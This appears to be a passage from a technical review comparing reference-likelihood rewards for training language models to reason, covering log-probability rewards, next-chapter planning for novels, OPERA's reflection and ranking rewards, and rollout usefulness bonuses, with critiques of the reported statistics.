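All the rewards based on reference answers gave about the same accuracy when the model chose its most likely answer. For Qwen on a second dataset, DeepScaleR, the two logarithmic rewards scored 37.9% and 38.1%, slightly below the verified reward's 38.3%, although Kwiatkowski and colleagues say that every likelihood-based variant beat the verified reward. These differences are well within the noise.

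The larger difference is in how the models spread probability across answers when they are uncertain. Lowering the probability of the right answer from 0.01 to almost zero barely reduces a probability reward, but it can reduce a logarithmic reward without limit. A model trained on log-probability therefore keeps some probability on every plausible answer. Internal rewards have the opposite effect and make models overconfident. But spreading probability this way makes sampled answers less accurate, at 44.2% against 55.4% for the verified reward.

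The starting score of 21% is suspiciously low. In *No Free Lunch*, the same Qwen model solved 63.6% of MATH500 before any training, which is more than any model in the table solved after training. The tests aren't identical, but Kwiatkowski and colleagues count an answer as correct only if it matches the reference answer, so much of the rise may again come from formatting. The comparison between rewards is more reliable than the size of the gain.

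### Why reasoning disappeared on long answers

Reference rewards are appealing mainly because they could work on tasks with no checker. Kwiatkowski and colleagues tested this on about 50,000 mathematical proofs and on Alpaca, a dataset of about 50,000 general instructions with mostly long answers.

VeriFree's reward failed on the proofs, as predicted. If a 200-token proof has a mean log-probability of −1.18, which is typical of Qwen before training, its total probability is about $10^{-103}$. The training method, RLOO, doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, so the differences between rollouts' rewards stayed tiny. Qwen's perplexity on the reference proofs stayed at 3.27.

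The log-probability reward lowered it to 2.77, the same as supervised fine-tuning without any reasoning. Over training, the reasoning shrank from 226 tokens to about 5, roughly the length of the formatting around it. The model had stopped reasoning, so the training had become supervised fine-tuning. Penalties that kept the reasoning long made the predictions worse. Starting from a model already fine-tuned to answer after reasoning kept the length stable, but the result again only matched plain fine-tuning.

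Before training, both models tended to predict the reference better after shorter reasoning, which explains the initial push toward brevity. Kwiatkowski and colleagues have no complete explanation for why the reasoning never returned to its earlier length, as it did when the answers were short. They suggest that long reasoning may take longer to train, or that a long answer gives the model room to reason internally while writing it. JEPO, a related method, was trained about ten times as long and eventually did better than supervised fine-tuning.

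Another possible cause is that the model is scored against a single reference when many answers would be good. Suppose a prompt asks for a novel recommendation, and the reference is equally likely to name any of 40 titles. A model that skips reasoning and gives each title a probability of 1/40 has an average log-probability of −3.69. If it instead reasons its way to one title, giving it a probability of 0.9 and splitting the remaining 0.1 evenly among the others, the average falls to −5.82, because the reference usually names a different book. The reward therefore discourages the model from settling on one title, even though any of the 40 would have been a good choice.

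A probability reward averages 0.025 in both cases, so it favors neither. JEPO averages the reference's probability over a group of rollouts before taking the logarithm, which rewards a group for trying different titles. But when four rollouts choose four different books, the average score improves only to −5.52. JEPO's reasoning also shrank to between 14 and 34 tokens in Kwiatkowski and colleagues' runs, which used groups of four. They didn't test whether the number of acceptable answers affects how much reasoning remains.

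These runs measured only how well the models predicted the references. Nobody rated the proofs or the answers, so the experiment can't show whether the responses became more useful.

The reference can also be just the next few tokens of any document. Reinforcement pre-training, as Kwiatkowski and colleagues describe it, inserts reasoning at chosen points in a text and rewards the model for correctly continuing the text over the next few tokens. RLP, which is also used during pretraining, rewards the model according to how much its reasoning raises the log-probability of the next token, compared with a prediction made without reasoning. Both methods turn ordinary text into training data for reasoning, but the model has to write a chain of reasoning for each reward, which covers just a few tokens.

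### Planning the next chapter of a novel

The best evidence from human readers comes from fiction. Gurung and Lapata (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to plan the next chapter of a book. They collected 30 novels published in or after 2024 and used 1,004 chapters from 22 of them for training. The model received the previous chapter, summaries of the plot and characters, and a short synopsis of what should happen next. It reasoned about this material and wrote a detailed plan.

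A frozen copy of the original model then computed the perplexity of the real next chapter, with and without the plan. The improvement is

$$I = \left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{PPL}(y^* \mid x, \text{plan})}{\mathrm{PPL}(y^* \mid x)}\right) \times 100\%$$

This reward has the same form as self-aligned reward, but it uses the perplexity of the novelist's chapter rather than the model's response. The scoring model never changes, so the policy can raise the reward only by writing a more informative plan.

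The improvements were small. In preliminary tests, the untrained model's plans made the chapter slightly harder to predict, with an average improvement of −0.06%. Gurung and Lapata therefore gave a reward of 0.5 for an improvement of at least 0.05%, 0.9 for at least 1%, and 1 for at least 2%. After training, the average improvement ranged from 0.60% for historical fiction to 1.68% for science fiction.

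To see whether this made better stories, people who work in creative writing compared pairs of chapters that the frozen model had written from the plans. They compared each pair of systems on 20 test chapters, with one judgment per chapter. The table shows the estimated probability that a reader prefers the chapter written from the trained planner's plan.

| Compared with | Overall | Creativity | Characters |
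|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | 76.5% | 81.2% | 46.7% |
| Plan from the untrained model | 64.7% | 70.6% | 61.5% |
| Writer fine-tuned on real chapters | 90.0% | 84.2% | 89.5% |

The second row isolates the effect of the reward, but its result is the least certain. The 64.7% matches 11 wins in 17 comparisons, with three ties left out. If readers had no preference, the trained planner would do at least that well about 17% of the time. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the benefit was smaller, and readers preferred the untrained planner for creativity and language.

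Gurung and Lapata also tested the reward's central assumption by comparing the improvement in perplexity with readers' preferences. Across 60 comparisons, the rank correlation was 0.33. This is modest, but the readers were judging long creative text, where the likelihood of the model's own words is a particularly poor guide to quality.

The fine-tuned writer did badly because it repeated itself, and readers preferred even the model without a plan to it. Training the writer to imitate the 1,004 chapters seems to have led to overfitting, while using the same chapters to reward planning did not. Kwiatkowski and colleagues found no such advantage over fine-tuning, but they had about 50 times as many examples and measured likelihood instead of asking readers.

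A plan can also be too vague to help with any particular story. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025) gives the example "the chapter is interesting" and describes a reward that also depends on another, randomly chosen chapter. A vague plan should help predict both chapters about equally, so it would presumably earn little reward when they are compared. Maximum mutual information penalizes stock replies for much the same reason.

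### OPERA's two rewards

*OPERA* (Jiang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) applies reference likelihood to creative writing more generally. Both parts of its reward score a reference response, so the reward isn't internal in the sense used here, although the paper calls it intrinsic and presents it as an objective alternative to language-model judges.

The first part rewards useful reflection. The method divides the model's reasoning into steps and computes the reference's log-probability after each one. A step counts as productive if it contains a phrase such as "wait" or "let me think" and the log-probability rises. With $k$ productive steps, the reward is $\tanh(k/2)$, which is 0.46 for one step, 0.76 for two and 0.96 for four. The reward levels off so that the model gains little from reflecting endlessly.

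The second part ranks a prompt's 16 rollouts by the log-probability of the reference given each rollout's full reasoning and response. A rollout's reward is the share of the other 15 that it outranks. An advantage of ranking is that a rise in likelihood shared by all 16 doesn't increase any rollout's reward.

The total reward for writing tasks is 0.7 times the reflection reward plus 0.3 times the ranking reward. For example, a rollout with two productive reflections that beats 10 of the others gets about 0.73.

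The reflection reward can favor reasoning that makes the reference less likely, because it counts rises in the reference's log-probability and ignores falls. Suppose the log-probability goes from −500 to −510, −505, −515 and −510, and both rises follow a "wait". The rollout gets full credit for two productive reflections, although the log-probability has fallen by 10 overall. Jiang and colleagues argue that ignoring the size of each change protects against small fluctuations, but random fluctuations would make about half of all reflections look productive. The ranking should place such rollouts low, but moving from last place to first adds only 0.30 to the reward, slightly less than the 0.32 for a single productive reflection. When Jiang and colleagues trained with the reflection reward alone, the score on one creative-writing benchmark fell from 72.9 to 68.6.

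### How much OPERA's rewards contributed

Before reinforcement learning, OPERA fine-tunes the model on 20,000 reasoning examples generated by a larger model, Qwen3-32B. Whenever Qwen3-32B reaches a reflection phrase, it writes several possible next steps and keeps the one that gives the lowest perplexity. This stage uses the model's own likelihood only to choose among samples. Reinforcement learning then runs for 26 steps on 1,165 writing prompts and 509 mathematics problems with checked answers.

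Jiang and colleagues write that Llama-3.1-8B's average score rose from 18.47 to 40.97, but the scores in their table average 20.91 and 47.01.

| Model | Before training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.91 | 44.30 | 47.01 |
| Qwen3-8B | 52.58 | 55.17 | 57.19 |

For Llama, fine-tuning on the larger model's reasoning supplied 23.4 of the 26.1 points, and the new rewards added the other 2.7. Three quarters of that 2.7-point gain comes from one of the six scores, which measures long-form generation on a benchmark called HelloBench. Jiang and colleagues rescale HelloBench scores to run from −300 to 100, which multiplies every difference by four. The reported standard deviation of this score is about 10 points.

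They also applied reinforcement learning to Qwen3-8B without the fine-tuning stage. They describe the result as a performance collapse, but the scores are close to those of the untrained model.

| Qwen3-8B | HelloBench, completion | HelloBench, generation | Creative Writing V3 | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 35.8 | 37.1 | 65.3 | 75.1 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 35.4 | 36.1 | 67.2 | 76.1 |
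| Both stages | 38.9 | 49.8 | 72.9 | 78.2 |

The rewards did little by themselves in 26 steps, but nothing here resembles the collapse that follows long training on confidence.

Language models judged all the writing, so the results could be skewed if those models favor predictable text. However, OPERA scored higher on all four writing measures than another copy of the fine-tuned model that had trained on the kind of judgment the benchmarks use. Jiang and colleagues trained that copy with a reward from a language model that graded responses against written criteria.

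### Whether reference likelihood stands in for preference

Jiang and colleagues argue that perplexity can be a proxy for human preference because good reasoning makes a good response less surprising to the model. Their mathematical analysis shows that a step with a positive reward makes the reference text more probable, which is true by definition, but it doesn't show that readers will like what the model writes next.

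Their experiment used 50 writing prompts with eight candidates each. They ranked the candidates by how probable each made an expert reference, and compared this ranking with scores from GPT-4o. The average Spearman correlation was 0.58, much higher than Gurung and Lapata's 0.33, but the scores came from GPT-4o instead of human readers. If GPT-4o also saw the expert reference while grading, part of the agreement would come from both measures favoring similarity to the same text.

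Both correlations describe text from before or after a short training run, and neither team tested whether they would survive longer optimization.

### When the other rollouts serve as references

A reference doesn't have to come from outside. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, describe a usefulness bonus that scores each rollout by how much it helps the model predict the other rollouts for the same prompt:

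$$r_{\text{useful}}(y_i) = \sum_{j \neq i}\big[\log \mathrm{PPL}(y_j \mid x) - \log \mathrm{PPL}(y_j \mid x, y_i)\big]$$

To compute the second term, the program adds story $y_i$ to the prompt as an example. The researchers standardize the bonus within each group and add a tenth of it to the main reward. They expect the bonus to be high for stories with a clear structure that carries over to other stories, and low for odd or broken ones.

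The bonus would probably also favor typical stories. Suppose six of eight rollouts are about a lighthouse keeper and the other two each have a different subject. Each lighthouse story lowers the log-perplexity of the other five lighthouse stories by 0.3 and of the two unusual stories by 0.05, for a total of 1.6. Each unusual story lowers the log-perplexity of all seven others by 0.05, for a total of 0.35. After standardization and scaling, the bonus is +0.06 for a lighthouse story and −0.17 for an unusual one. Beating one more rollout adds 0.14 to the main reward, so an unusual story would have to win about two more comparisons to make up the difference.

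This makes the bonus a softer version of a reward for belonging to the largest cluster of answers. Like that reward, it could strengthen itself as lighthouse stories become more common. Subtracting from the perplexity without the example does limit one kind of sameness, because seeing a stock phrase in another story barely lowers its perplexity if the prompt already makes the phrase predictable. The bonus is therefore highest for details that the rollouts share but the prompt doesn't suggest, such as the same unusual name for the heroine.

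Motwani and colleagues tested the bonus only in combination with an opposing one, which rewards stories for differing from the rest of the group. The table shows win rates against the untrained model, as judged by GPT-5.2.

| Reward | Creative Writing V3 | FictionBench |
|---|---|---|
| Main reward | 69.3% | 73.9% |
| Main reward + exploration bonus | 48.9% | 60.0% |
| Main reward + both bonuses | 51.1% | 66.0% |

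Adding the usefulness bonus recovered some of what the exploration bonus had lost, but the main reward alone still did better. On a third writing benchmark, both versions with bonuses scored slightly higher than the main reward alone. These results don't show whether the usefulness bonus makes stories more alike. Testing this would require training with that bonus alone and comparing many stories for the same prompt.

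### Style, substance and the supply of references

A likelihood score covers every token of the reference, including the many that carry little of its meaning. Suppose a 200-token reference answer to a medical question contains five tokens that state the dose. Reasoning that sets the right tone might raise the log-probability of the other 195 tokens by 0.02 each, for a total of 3.9. Reasoning that works out the correct dose might raise that of the five dose tokens by 0.5 each, for a total of 2.5. The reasoning that sets the tone would earn the higher reward, even though the dose matters far more to a patient.

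The risk is probably greater in OPERA's ranking than in Gurung and Lapata's method. OPERA scores the reference after the model's full response, so a response in the same style makes the reference easier to predict. In Gurung and Lapata's story experiments, only the plan affects the score. Chapters written from the trained and untrained models' plans were similar in length and vocabulary, which suggests that readers were responding to the content.

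References also limit what a model can learn. In Gurung and Lapata's initial tests, readers almost always preferred the novelist's chapter to the model's, so the model had plenty of room to improve. A reference no better than the model's own responses would mostly teach it a different style. Good references can be expensive or hard to share. Gurung and Lapata bought their 30 books and can't release the dataset because the books are under copyright.

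Motwani and colleagues' main method uses no reference texts. A frozen copy of the starting model compares pairs of stories on 13 written criteria, such as plot and character, and training introduces the criteria one at a time. The reward comes from these comparisons and doesn't use the likelihood of any text. Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories and preferred the trained model's story to the original model's 70.5% of the time. This human evaluation is much larger than the one for next-chapter planning.
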